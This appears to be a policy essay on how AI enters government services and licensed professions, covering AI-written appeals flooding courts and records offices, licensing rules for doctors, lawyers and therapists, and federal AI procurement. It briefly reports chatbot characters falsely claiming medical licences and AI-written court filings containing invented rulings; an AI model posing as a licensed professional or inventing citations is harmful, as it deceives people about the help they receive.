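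In a Dutch parliamentary debate in early December 2026, Van der Burg called saving €3.5 billion his main task. Two opposition members, Mohammed Mohandis and Stephan van Baarle, supported using AI to reduce officials' workload on the condition that people could still have contact with the government, according to Dagblad010's *Kamer wil slagvaardige overheid, wat dat betekent niet duidelijk* (2026). France's condition that AI must not replace civil servants is stricter about jobs.

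A government could meet both conditions and still delegate most of its decisions if officials kept their jobs and saw claimants but approved whatever the software recommended.

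## What records show about AI-written requests to public bodies

A benefit office can come under pressure to delegate work to AI even without competitors or budget cuts. If claimants use AI to write their appeals, the office has to handle more and longer letters with the same staff.

Suppose the office receives 1,000 appeals a month and spends 30 minutes on each, or 500 hours in all. Once claimants start using chatbots, the number of appeals rises by a fifth, and each takes 45 minutes because the letters are longer. The officers now need 900 hours but still have 500, or 25 minutes per appeal. They can let a queue build up, skim the letters or have software read them.

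### A dataset of 84 surges

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines agentic flooding as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains a government service. Its definition of agents includes ordinary chatbots that can search the web.

Flooding can be quantitative, when the number of requests rises, or qualitative, when each request becomes more complex. They need different remedies. In the example above, a limit on appeals could bring the number back to 1,000, but the office would still need 750 hours to read them.

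The study is based on the theory that people tend to make a request when they expect the benefit to be worth the effort. AI reduces the effort by explaining the rules, filling in forms and handling tiresome correspondence. Simpler technology has had the same effect. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%.

Schmitz and colleagues had a language model search for affected services in 12 countries, across 13 areas of government such as tax, health and the courts. It proposed 2,288 candidates. They kept a candidate only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier, there was evidence that requests had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. After human checks, 84 cases from 11 countries remained. Government officials attributed the change to AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources did so in the other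 26.

Requests became more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, including 42 where both happened. In 87% of cases, people used AI to write the text and did the rest themselves, so few of these surges yet involve software that deals with an office on its own.

Schmitz and colleagues state that their data don't support causal or quantitative claims about AI's role. They looked only for surges, so they can't say what share of services has had one. Only 25 cases include figures over time, and some of those figures started rising before ChatGPT came out. Officials may also notice AI more easily in a long letter than in a short form, which would make complex requests look more common than they are.

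Those who think AI is involved argue that otherwise many separate bodies would have had to make the same mistake independently. But officials in different countries read similar news about chatbots, and an overstretched agency might find it easier to blame AI than its own decisions.

### German social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes about benefits, pensions and health insurance. Schmitz and colleagues write that some of these courts largely attribute a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 to AI. The judges' association NRV (2026) says the 55% refers to urgent proceedings in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, and that AI explains only part of the rise. In urgent proceedings, a judge makes a provisional ruling for someone who can't wait for a full case. Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) reports that ordinary claims in the state rose by 9.3%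 to 66,308 but were still 26% below their 2018 level.

The social court in Duisburg (Sozialgericht Duisburg), one of eight in the state, gives more detail in its *Pressebericht 2025* (2026). The percentages in the last three rows are calculated from the court's figures.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims | 8,865 | 9,770 | +10.2% |
| Urgent applications | 705 | 1,080 | +53.2% |
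| All new cases | 9,570 | 10,850 | +13.4% |
| New cases per full-time judge | 306 | 369 | +21% |
| Orders in urgent proceedings | 246 | 387 | +57% |
| Judgments | 636 | 574 | −10% |

The court thinks AI is largely responsible for the jump in urgent applications, which came mainly in the second half of the year. Many applicants had no lawyer and used chatbots because they faced a language barrier or because few lawyers specialise in social law. Their filings are often extremely long, and judges regularly find invented rulings in them.

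However, urgent applications account for only 375 of the 1,280 extra cases. Cases per judge also rose because the court had the equivalent of 29.4 full-time judges, down from 31.3. Judges issued more urgent orders and fewer judgments. Urgent cases may have taken time away from ordinary ones, but having fewer judges could also explain the drop in judgments. Ordinary claims still took less time on average, 13.65 months compared with 14.8 the year before.

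The surge has plausible causes besides AI. The Duisburg court mentions that a regional authority changed its practice on funding assistants for children in nurseries, which led mostly to urgent cases. In the neighbouring state of Hesse, new cases rose by almost 20% in 2025. The state's social courts point to the weak economy and the cost of living (Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen, 2026).

The rise has since accelerated. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) reports that urgent cases against job centres, which decide on basic income support, rose by 125% nationally between January and July 2026 compared with a year earlier, while ordinary claims rose by 19%. Advocacy groups blame job centres' harsher decisions. About a third of the claims that courts completed in 2025 led to at least a partial correction, so many claimants had good reason to complain, whether or not AI wrote their letters.

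Nobody has counted the AI-written filings. In May 2026, the German government told parliament that it had no reliable figures showing an increase (Bundesregierung, *Einsatz, Chancen und Risiken künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz*, 2026). Researchers could learn more by comparing claimants with and without lawyers. If job centres had only become harsher, urgent applications should rise in both groups, but if chatbots were the cause, they should rise much more among claimants without lawyers.

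### Freedom-of-information requests

Freedom-of-information laws let people request documents from public bodies, usually at little or no cost. According to Schmitz and colleagues, the Australian government considered reintroducing fees for these requests, citing a wave of AI-generated submissions.

Officials have told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces freedom of information law in Britain, that AI-written requests can be long, repetitive and hard to understand. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may explain the increase in requests that many public bodies saw in 2025. The data journalist Miller (2026), in *Freedom of Information in the news*, reports an ICO poll in which around 12% of people said they had made a request because AI prompted them to. If that held for all British adults, it would be more than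 six million people, so some respondents probably had other kinds of enquiry in mind. The ICO's director for freedom of information told MPs he couldn't say definitively that AI had caused the rise in complaints to the ICO.

US federal agencies received a record 1.7 million public records requests in 2025, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026). David Cuillier, a researcher at the University of Florida, concluded that people had used AI to write all or part of at least 29% of the requests the Department of Education received in July 2026. Before 2025, the share was close to zero. Some of these people would have written to the department anyway, so the 29% doesn't measure how much work AI added.

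Companies also account for part of the American surge. SmartProcure and Pursuit each send about 180,000 requests a year, and Pursuit uses AI to turn the records into leads for businesses that want to sell to governments. The town clerk of Panton, Vermont, which has 660 residents, used to get about one request a year from SmartProcure but now gets one every quarter, and other companies write at least monthly. This is a clear case of spillover, in which competition between companies creates work for a sheltered public office.

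### Rationing

A public body can respond to a surge in requests by suppressing demand, for example by charging fees, limiting the number of requests or requiring in-person appointments. It can also increase its capacity by hiring staff, redesigning the service or using AI itself. Of these responses, only using AI can amount to delegation.

Governments responded to AI in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, mostly in small ways such as publishing guidance. They made requests harder to make in 14 cases, redesigned part of the service in 13 and introduced AI tools in 21. Japanese authorities blocked some submissions to a public consultation by internet address. As civil claims became more complex, South Korea's courts got a service for checking whether case numbers are real. Outside the dataset, Chautauqua County in New York hired a paralegal after its records requests doubled.

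Sheltered bodies can ration their services more safely than firms. An insurer that charges for complaints or takes a year to answer them may lose customers to a rival, but a claimant in Duisburg can't take the case to a competing court. A court can therefore keep judges in charge of every decision and let people wait. Schmitz and colleagues consider it plausible that governments will again respond mainly by suppressing demand, because they can introduce a fee quickly, while redesigning a service can take years.

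This harms the public through fees, delays and claims that people never make. German social courts rarely charge claimants and don't require them to have a lawyer, as Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026) explains. Saxony's justice minister is considering a fee after courts there received filings of up to 300 pages, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026). Medienservice Sachsen's *Steigende Verfahrenszahlen an den Gerichten der Sächsischen Sozialgerichtsbarkeit* reports that new cases in Saxony rose by 8.2% in 2025.

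A fee can deter strong claims while letting weaker ones through. Suppose one person has a 90% chance of winning €200, worth €180 on average, and another has a 10% chance of winning €3,000, worth €300. If a chatbot writes the letters, both will file. A fee of €200 stops the first person but not the second. Refunding the fee to winners would make the first claim worthwhile again, but someone living on benefits may not have €200 to pay in advance.

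Some public services could afford to keep humans in charge partly because many people never asked for what they were entitled to. Schmitz and colleagues point out that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. If AI helps those who haven't claimed to do so, the government will need more money even if every new claim is valid. A fee or a difficult form would save money by deterring eligible people from claiming.

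The law also limits rationing. The ICO tells public bodies that they must answer a valid request even if AI wrote it. In December 2026, Miller reported that the regulator had taken enforcement action against a council over its backlog and that another public body had received a reprimand for "suspending" a requester's rights. Many countries prohibit fees for welfare applications. Some US states, however, have made it easier for officials to refuse records requests.

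Nonprofits can ration too. If a nonprofit runs a free website for research papers and submissions double because authors write with AI, it could limit each person to two papers a month. Unlike a publisher that charges authors for each paper, the nonprofit would not lose income from this limit.

The limit might achieve little, because it wouldn't restrict how many people submit, and co-authors could take turns. It would also affect researchers who don't use AI, since one who had finished three good papers in a month would have to hold one back or ask a colleague to submit it.

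### Whether public bodies have automated the decisions

In the cases that Schmitz and colleagues found, public bodies responded to surges in requests more often with AI tools than with barriers to requests. But nearly all of these tools handle a single step. Brazilian officials use AI to help detect fake medical certificates in claims for disability benefit, and British planners use it to analyse sentiment in comments on local plans. Schmitz and colleagues found no precedent for using AI agents more comprehensively in response to a surge, although some countries already let software handle routine cases for other reasons.

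German courts have been similarly cautious. Lower Saxony is developing MAKI, a system to analyse files and filings when a court faces thousands of similar cases. The federal government insists that a person must make the final decision and take responsibility for it.

A tool that handles only one step of a decision can still determine the outcome. If 3,000 residents comment on a housing plan and the planner reads only the software's summary, that summary in effect determines which objections count. A benefits officer who rejects every claim whose certificate the software flags as suspicious, without checking any of them, has delegated those rejections. The published records show which tools public bodies introduced, but not how officials use them. They can also miss undisclosed use, such as a judge asking a chatbot to summarize a 300-page filing without telling anyone.

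The pressure to delegate is probably strongest where an office has to answer every request by a deadline but can't charge a fee or hire more staff. Researchers could test this by comparing records offices in the American states whose new laws make it easier to refuse requests with similar offices elsewhere, and counting how often officials release or withhold a document on AI's recommendation without reading it. If rationing takes the place of delegation, officials should do this less often in the states that made refusal easier.

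## Which tasks the law reserves for human professionals

A law can prevent an office from letting AI decide its cases, even when the office has a backlog and may have good reasons to do so. More than a fifth of US workers hold an occupational licence, and each licence reserves something for its holder, though often less than clients assume. A law can reserve a title or signature for a licensed professional without requiring that professional to make the underlying judgement.

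### Titles, signatures and acts

A title rule controls who may use the name of a profession. PYMNTS's *California Bill Targets Misleading AI Used in Healthcare* describes a bill that bars AI systems from using words or letters that falsely imply a healthcare licence. The bill, which became law in October 2025, still allows a chatbot to tell someone that a rash looks like shingles, as long as it doesn't pose as a doctor.

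Some chatbots break even this rule. White (2026) reports in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* that characters on five companion and role-playing websites claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave false licence numbers. A month earlier, the state had sued another such site, Character.AI, over similar claims.

A signature rule requires a licensed person to approve the result. A pharmacist needs a doctor's signature before dispensing morphine, but the signature doesn't show who or what chose the dose.

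An act rule reserves the work itself. If only a licensed therapist may hold a therapy session, a company can't have software hold it and then have a therapist sign the notes. Act rules protect human judgement best, but how much they protect depends on how lawmakers define the act. England and Wales reserve six legal activities for authorised people, including the conduct of litigation but not ordinary legal advice. Most US states treat advice on a person's own case as practising law. A chatbot that tells a tenant in Leeds how to fight an eviction may therefore be lawful, while the same chatbot may break the law in Chicago.

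### How AI can take over the judgement behind a signature

A doctor can delegate a judgement to AI and still sign for it, much like the benefit officers who spent two and a half minutes on each claim they signed. Suppose a clinic buys an AI system that drafts prescriptions. In the first year, the doctor spends six minutes on each patient and chooses a drug before looking at the draft. By the third year, the clinic has given the doctor far more patients, so the doctor spends 40 seconds on each draft and changes almost none. A licensed doctor still signs every prescription and could lose that licence over a bad one, but the AI system now chooses the drugs.

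Something similar happened at the US insurer Cigna with much simpler software. In 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, after a program flagged tests that didn't match the patient's diagnosis. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Many states expect a doctor to review such refusals, and doctors had signed off on all of these. Cigna disputed the report and said the program sped up payment for routine tests.

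California already required a licensed professional to make any refusal of care on grounds of medical necessity. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on those grounds. The professional must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances. If the insurer refuses care, it must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. State regulators can also inspect the software.

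A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a file could hardly claim to have considered all that. But the law sets no minimum time, and it lets software recommend a refusal before the doctor opens the file. Insurers must also answer most requests within five business days and urgent ones within 72 hours, which gives an insurer with too few doctors a reason to hurry them.

The law also seems to let software approve requests. This makes sense as protection for patients, since a wrongly approved scan costs the insurer money, while a patient can die if a scan is wrongly refused. But it does less to keep people in charge, because if an insurer approves 90 of every 100 requests, AI could settle those 90 without a doctor.

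### California's 2026 laws on doctors and lawyers

On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws on AI in medicine and legal practice. Newsom's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes the medical law, AB 1979, as "empowering doctors to make the final call".

Legislators weakened that law considerably before it passed. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the April version required clinics and hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on an AI system's output, and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgement before approving a decision. In May the state's hospital association urged legislators to vote no unless the bill was amended. Writing for the association in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, Farouk (2026) argued that AI tools save lives, reduce burnout and only assist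 clinicians.

A later analysis by the Medical Board of California shows that by July the bill only required employers to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that professionals could still exercise independent judgement. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), keeps this wording. The doctor who signs after 40 seconds would probably have put the clinic in breach of the April version, but under the final one the clinic can point out that the doctor was always free to disagree.

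Another, firmer clause bars clinics and hospitals from using AI to "independently perform" a clinical function that the law reserves for licence holders, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. Without the second restriction, a clinic could hire low-paid assistants and have AI direct them. Both restrictions take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*.

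The law on legal practice is worded more strictly. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), a lawyer "shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence" and must personally verify every citation in a court filing. The governor's office describes this as a ban on *fully* handing over core legal work. A lawyer who checks the citations in an AI-written brief and rewrites a few paragraphs would therefore probably comply, even if AI chose the argument.

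Lawyers don't expect much to change. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* predicts that the ban will do little to deter lawyers from using AI as a tool, and Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* quotes a Berkeley specialist who calls the law largely "duplicative" of existing ethics rules. A broader rule bars arbitrators, who settle disputes outside court, from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. But arbitrators do much of their thinking alone, so the parties would rarely find out if one broke the rule.

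### Bans on AI therapy

Illinois came closer to reserving therapy itself for licensed professionals. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, make independent therapeutic decisions or detect emotions. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

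The same act allows AI to write treatment plans and requires only that the professional review and approve them. A therapist could therefore hold every session in person but approve whatever plan the software proposes, thereby delegating the direction of the treatment to the software.

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, but their bans differ. Colorado's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) lets AI talk with a client if the therapist takes part in real time. Vermont exempts services under an approved review board, Digital Health Insights reports. Tennessee's law mainly stops companies from presenting an AI system as a qualified mental health professional.

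California nearly joined them. A therapy bill passed the Senate by 40 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 74 to 1, but Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed the other two, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). The Office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, says it would have stopped companies from offering therapy through companion chatbots. AB 1979 limits clinical AI only in clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices, so those limits don't apply to a company that sells a therapy app directly to the public, though the law does extend medical privacy rules to health chatbots.

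### Prescription renewals in Utah

A state that reserves a task for professionals can also make exceptions. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic handles prescription renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes renewals as routine administrative work that often slows clinics down. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* cites innovation, better care, more capacity and lower costs as reasons for relaxing the rules.

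The system renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the medicine. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. It may not start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

The state has published results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Doctors reviewed every recommendation and, as TechTarget also reports, agreed with most.

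High agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because most patients who are stable on a medicine should have it renewed. If 95 of every 100 requests deserve renewal, a system that approved everything would be right 95% of the time but miss all five patients who needed a change. A more useful measure would be how many of those five the system sends to a doctor. It passes on a high share of cases, which suggests that it is fairly cautious. The doctors also knew the system's recommendation, which may have influenced them. A stricter test would have them decide a sample of cases without seeing it.

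The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the system should have to consult the health records kept by a patient's regular doctor. It compares the benefits of those records with the information clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions. This is the right comparison for judging safety, because a hurried doctor may not read the full record either.

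The pilot also shows that a profession may have little control over its own licence. A licence protects doctors' judgement from unlicensed competitors, but not from a government that wants cheaper renewals. The physicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah said the programme had blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026). Their board asked the state to suspend the programme, and the AI office replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation in this first phase.

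### AI inside the licence

In May 2025, England's regulator of solicitors, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, authorised Garfield.Law, a law firm built around AI. The firm helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The client has to approve each step, the software doesn't suggest case law, and named solicitors remain accountable for what it produces.

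Such a firm can put more pressure on other solicitors than an unlicensed app can, because the law lets it do everything they do. A solicitor who charges £150 for a letter demanding payment now has a licensed rival that charges a few pounds. The effect may be small in this market, since a builder who is owed £400 would rarely have hired a solicitor anyway. The authorisation doesn't show how well the firm's claims do in court.

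Ownership rules can matter as much as rules about AI. Most US states forbid non-lawyers to own a share of a law firm. Arizona dropped this ban in 2021, and in 2025 it licensed a law firm owned by the accounting company KPMG. Utah has allowed outside ownership in a trial since 2020. Lawyers in these firms still do the reserved work, but outside investors can now profit if each lawyer signs more of it. A lawyer employed by outside investors is less free than a partner who owns the firm to accept lower earnings and read every document.

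### Schools that ban student use

Institutions can also reserve work for people when no licensing law requires it. In September 2026, the two largest US school districts announced bans on student use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

These bans fit Cowen's view of sheltered institutions quite well, but the work the districts reserve is unusual. A school asks a ten-year-old for an essay only because writing it teaches the child something, so the school saves nothing if AI writes it more cheaply.

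The bans apply to students, so they don't necessarily stop teachers or administrators from delegating decisions to AI. A teacher might forbid students to use a chatbot but still use one to mark their essays. Students can also use AI on their own phones at home, where a district has little power to enforce its rule.

### What the public would let AI take over

Legislators can repeal any of these rules, so their future depends partly on what voters want. The Harvard researchers Simon Friis and James Riley studied this in *Performance or Principle*. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, they surveyed 2,357 US adults about AI that replaces workers (automation) and AI that helps them (augmentation). The sample matched the census on basic demographics and produced 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations, according to the abstract of *Are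 some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). Each person rated ten occupations on average.

Friis and Riley wanted to separate objections to AI's performance from objections of principle, so they asked about current AI and about a more advanced AI that does the job better and more cheaply than a person. Someone who objects only because AI makes mistakes should accept the advanced version, but someone who thinks the job belongs to humans should still refuse it.

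*Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that Americans accepted automating about 30% of occupations today, and 58% if AI was better and cheaper. Between 94% and 96% supported AI as an aid. Only 12% of occupations were off limits on moral grounds, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership.

The overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any one job, because each occupation received only about 25 ratings. People may also feel differently about an imaginary AI doctor than about a real one treating their mother. The percentages are shares of occupations, so a rare trade counts as much as nursing.

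Even so, the results suggest that a rule is vulnerable if people support it only because they think AI does the job badly. Part of the case for the Illinois act depends on that belief. The act's stated purpose includes protecting people from "unqualified" providers, and a system that outperformed most therapists would undermine that argument. But a supporter of the bill told Illinois House Democrats that no cost saving justifies compromising on a "very human skillset". This objection is closer to a principle, and therapy is one of the jobs that Friis and Riley found people want to keep human whatever AI can do.

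Licensing laws don't closely match these moral objections. No licensing law reserves the work of American clergy, and many licensed trades have nothing to do with care or faith. Customers might protect work that the law doesn't, but only as long as enough of them will pay extra for a human. Riley warns in *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs*, from Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, that businesses may put off customers by automating work in which people value a "personal touch".

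### Protecting the public or protecting incumbents

Supporters of licensing argue that clients can't judge professional work themselves. A patient may not learn that a diagnosis was wrong until it is too late, so the state checks the doctor's training in advance and can take the licence away afterwards. The state can't strike off a chatbot in the same sense, though it can fine the company. National Nurses United, a union that campaigned for AB 1979, adds that nurses catch errors every day before the errors reach patients.

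Critics argue that licensing protects existing licence holders. In Illinois this was an open aim. *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2025) quotes a description of the law as protecting patients and "the jobs of Illinois’ thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979, and the California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 doctors, sponsored the law on insurance refusals, according to the California State Senate.

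Economic research gives the critics some support. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing* (2023), Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas studied occupations that some US states license and others don't. They estimated that licensing raised wages, reduced employment and left workers and consumers worse off overall. The study offers little evidence about surgeons, whom every state licenses, and it predates serious competition from AI. But a ban on AI therapy also hurts some people who can't afford or find a therapist.

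Both sides could be right about Illinois, since a rule can protect both patients and incomes. For human control of decisions, it matters more that professionals can protect their incomes without continuing to exercise their own judgement. A rule that a doctor must sign every prescription keeps doctors employed even if AI chooses all the drugs. The nurses' association backed the stricter April version of AB 1979, so professional bodies sometimes seek more than a signature requirement. But a profession with too much work and a secure fee for each signature would have little reason to object to the clinic in the earlier example.

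### Clients who bypass the profession

Clients can also avoid licensed professionals. People may diagnose themselves or argue their own case in court, and the Illinois act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. California's new citation rule applies to lawyers, so people who represent themselves with a chatbot's help don't have the same duty to verify each citation.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 bills on chatbots in 2026. One of the broadest, New York's S7263, would make companies that run chatbots liable for substantive advice that a human would need a licence to give (Yolin, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, 2026). Dechert notes that the bill covers many professions, unlike the therapy laws. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right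 of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that a company couldn't escape liability by telling users that the chatbot isn't human.

The bill reached the Senate floor in March 2026 but has not become law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), introduced in August, is another bill about chatbots that impersonate professionals.

Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that S7263 goes far beyond impersonation and leaves courts to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. The line is hard to draw in a conversation. Telling a tenant how long people usually have to answer an eviction notice is information, but if the tenant then pastes in the notice and asks what to write, the reply is probably legal advice. A cautious company might block both questions, and a tenant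 who can't afford a lawyer would lose the only help available.

Without such a law, licensed professionals can lose clients to AI. Suppose an Illinois therapist sees 30 clients a week and six of them leave for a chatbot that costs almost nothing. The therapist can't cut prices by letting AI conduct some sessions, because the act forbids it, and using AI for notes and billing saves only an hour or two. Human therapists could still conduct every therapy session in the state while more and more people who would once have seen one talk to chatbots instead.

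## How AI enters public bodies through procurement

Public bodies buy most of their software, so an office can end up using AI without its managers deciding to. A supplier may add AI to a program the office already uses, or a contractor may use AI in its work for the office. Officials who decide benefit claims or building permits rarely need a professional licence, so purchasing terms may limit the use of AI in their offices more than licensing law does.

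### The US purchasing rules

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the US president's budget office, issued memoranda on how federal agencies use AI (M-25-21) and how they buy it (M-25-22). An official quoted by the White House (2025) blamed a "widening gap" in agencies' adoption of AI largely on bureaucracy and outdated purchasing. OMB therefore wanted the memoranda to speed up adoption as well as control it.

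M-25-21 sets conditions for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) lists the main conditions, which require agencies to assess the system's likely effects, test it before use, have someone who didn't develop it review it, provide human oversight and offer people an appeal. According to National Law Review, agencies must also stop or pause a high-impact system that doesn't comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a condition that would be an "unacceptable impediment" to the agency's work, and small pilots are exempt from the full requirements.

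Someone in the agency has to judge whether a system's output is a principal basis for the decision. The output clearly is one if benefit officers sign two hundred AI recommendations a day. But the agency has an incentive to class the officers' own judgement as the real basis, because it can then avoid the conditions that apply when the output is a principal basis.

Memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), directs agencies to write contracts that protect government data, make it affordable to change supplier, and let the agency keep testing the system on data the supplier can't see. It applies to tenders issued from 30 September 2025 and to later renewals of older contracts. It does not cover national security systems, AI embedded in common commercial products, or AI that a contractor uses at its own option, so an agency could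 follow it carefully and still end up with a lot of AI that it never assessed.

### Introductory prices

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates framework deals that let any federal agency order on the same pre-agreed terms. GSA (2025) announced in August that agencies could buy OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. Within about two weeks it had made similar deals for Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*.

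A manager who wants to spend $500,000 on software usually has to explain what it is for. A $1 purchase needs no such explanation, so an agency can give its whole staff a chatbot without deciding which work AI should do.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, argued in March 2026 that the real costs of these deals would come later. She wrote that agencies will lose the leverage they have today when their contracts come up for renewal. FedScoop reports her view that staff build their projects and habits around a tool, which makes it hard to give up even if the agency is legally free to do so.

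The first deals came up for renewal at the end of September 2026. The current terms come from GSA's *Buy SI*, where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.

| Tool | Price in August 2025 | Terms in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off the price of usage until December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per agency | 40% off the price of usage until January 2029 |
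| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |

An agency that uses $1 million worth of ChatGPT a year at list prices now pays $500,000, up from $1. Tillipman was right that the nominal prices would end, though the new terms are milder than a supplier might have demanded from customers who could not easily leave. According to GSA, the OpenAI deal has no access fee or minimum spend, so an agency pays nothing once it stops using ChatGPT.

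Paying for usage could lead managers to discourage trivial requests. It could also lead them to delegate more staff work to AI, because that may be the easiest way to justify the bill. Comparing how agencies used ChatGPT and Gemini after September 2026 would help separate these effects, because only ChatGPT's price changed.

GSA says its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion. That figure presumably compares what agencies paid with commercial prices, so it would include savings on tools they would never have bought at full price.

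The English health service went through a longer version of this sequence. In March 2020 the American software company Palantir began work on a store of Covid-19 data for £1. That December it won a two-year contract worth about £23 million, and in November 2023 a group led by Palantir won a contract of up to seven years, worth up to £330 million. The last contract followed a competitive tender, so the £1 deal doesn't prove that the health service was locked in. But Palantir entered the tender with more than three years' experience of the service's data, which no rival could match. The platform mainly combines records so that staff can plan operations and discharges, so it is an aid unless staff start accepting its plans without reading them.

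### AI added to existing software

Some agencies acquire AI without asking for it. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined 44 federal AI contracts and agreements for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) and found that companies had introduced AI to some agencies that had no specific requirement for it. In one case, the General Services Administration bought a building management platform that came with a chatbot, according to k4i's *Buy, Build, or Let the Vendor Decide*.

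A chatbot that answers questions about buildings does little harm, but an update could also add AI to the software a benefit office uses to manage claims. Officers might then find a suggested outcome at the top of every file. Nobody in the office would have chosen to delegate anything, and keeping people in charge would depend on someone noticing the new feature and switching it off. The supplier would probably have added it because rival software companies were adding AI too, in which case competition between those companies would have brought AI into the office.

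Whether M-25-22 covers a product with AI features depends on how widely the product is sold and how much it does besides AI. Vought gives the example of a word processor, which is probably exempt if it only suggests text and corrects spelling, but probably covered if an agency uses it mainly for its AI functions. An exempt program could therefore become covered long after its purchase, as its users' habits change. Vought advises agencies to consider requiring suppliers to give notice before adding new AI features. GSA tells agencies that their existing tools may already contain AI.

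### Contractors and market pressure

Outsourcing is the route by which procurement can bring market pressure into a sheltered body most directly, since contractors, unlike ministries, have rivals.

Suppose a ministry invites bids to assess disability claims and awards up to 50 points for price and up to 50 for quality. The cheapest bidder gets all 50 points for price, and each of the others gets 50 times the lowest price divided by its own price. One company has clinicians read every file and charges £100 per claim. A second has clinicians sign assessments written by AI and charges £60. The second company scores 50 for price and the first scores 30, so the first can win only if it scores more than 20 points higher on quality. If it loses, it will probably use AI the same way in its next bid. The ministry will then have delegated most of its assessments to AI without mentioning AI in any tender.

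The ministry could prevent this by requiring a clinician to assess each file before seeing any AI output. Every bidder would have to charge for that time, so a company that kept people in charge would no longer be at a disadvantage. The ministry would pay more, and its funder would have to accept that.

M-25-22, the US government's memo on federal AI procurement, doesn't govern AI that contractors use at their own option. It asks agencies to decide whether a tender should require bidders to disclose their use of AI. An agency that doesn't require disclosure may never learn that a contractor is using AI.

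Medicare's WISeR programme shows how payment terms can conflict with human review. Medicare pays technology companies to use AI in checking whether certain treatments should be covered before patients receive them. Langevin worries that this could delay or deny necessary care. The programme began in six states in January 2026. When Medicare announced it, the agency said companies would earn a share of the spending they averted, but only licensed clinicians could make the final decision to refuse a request.

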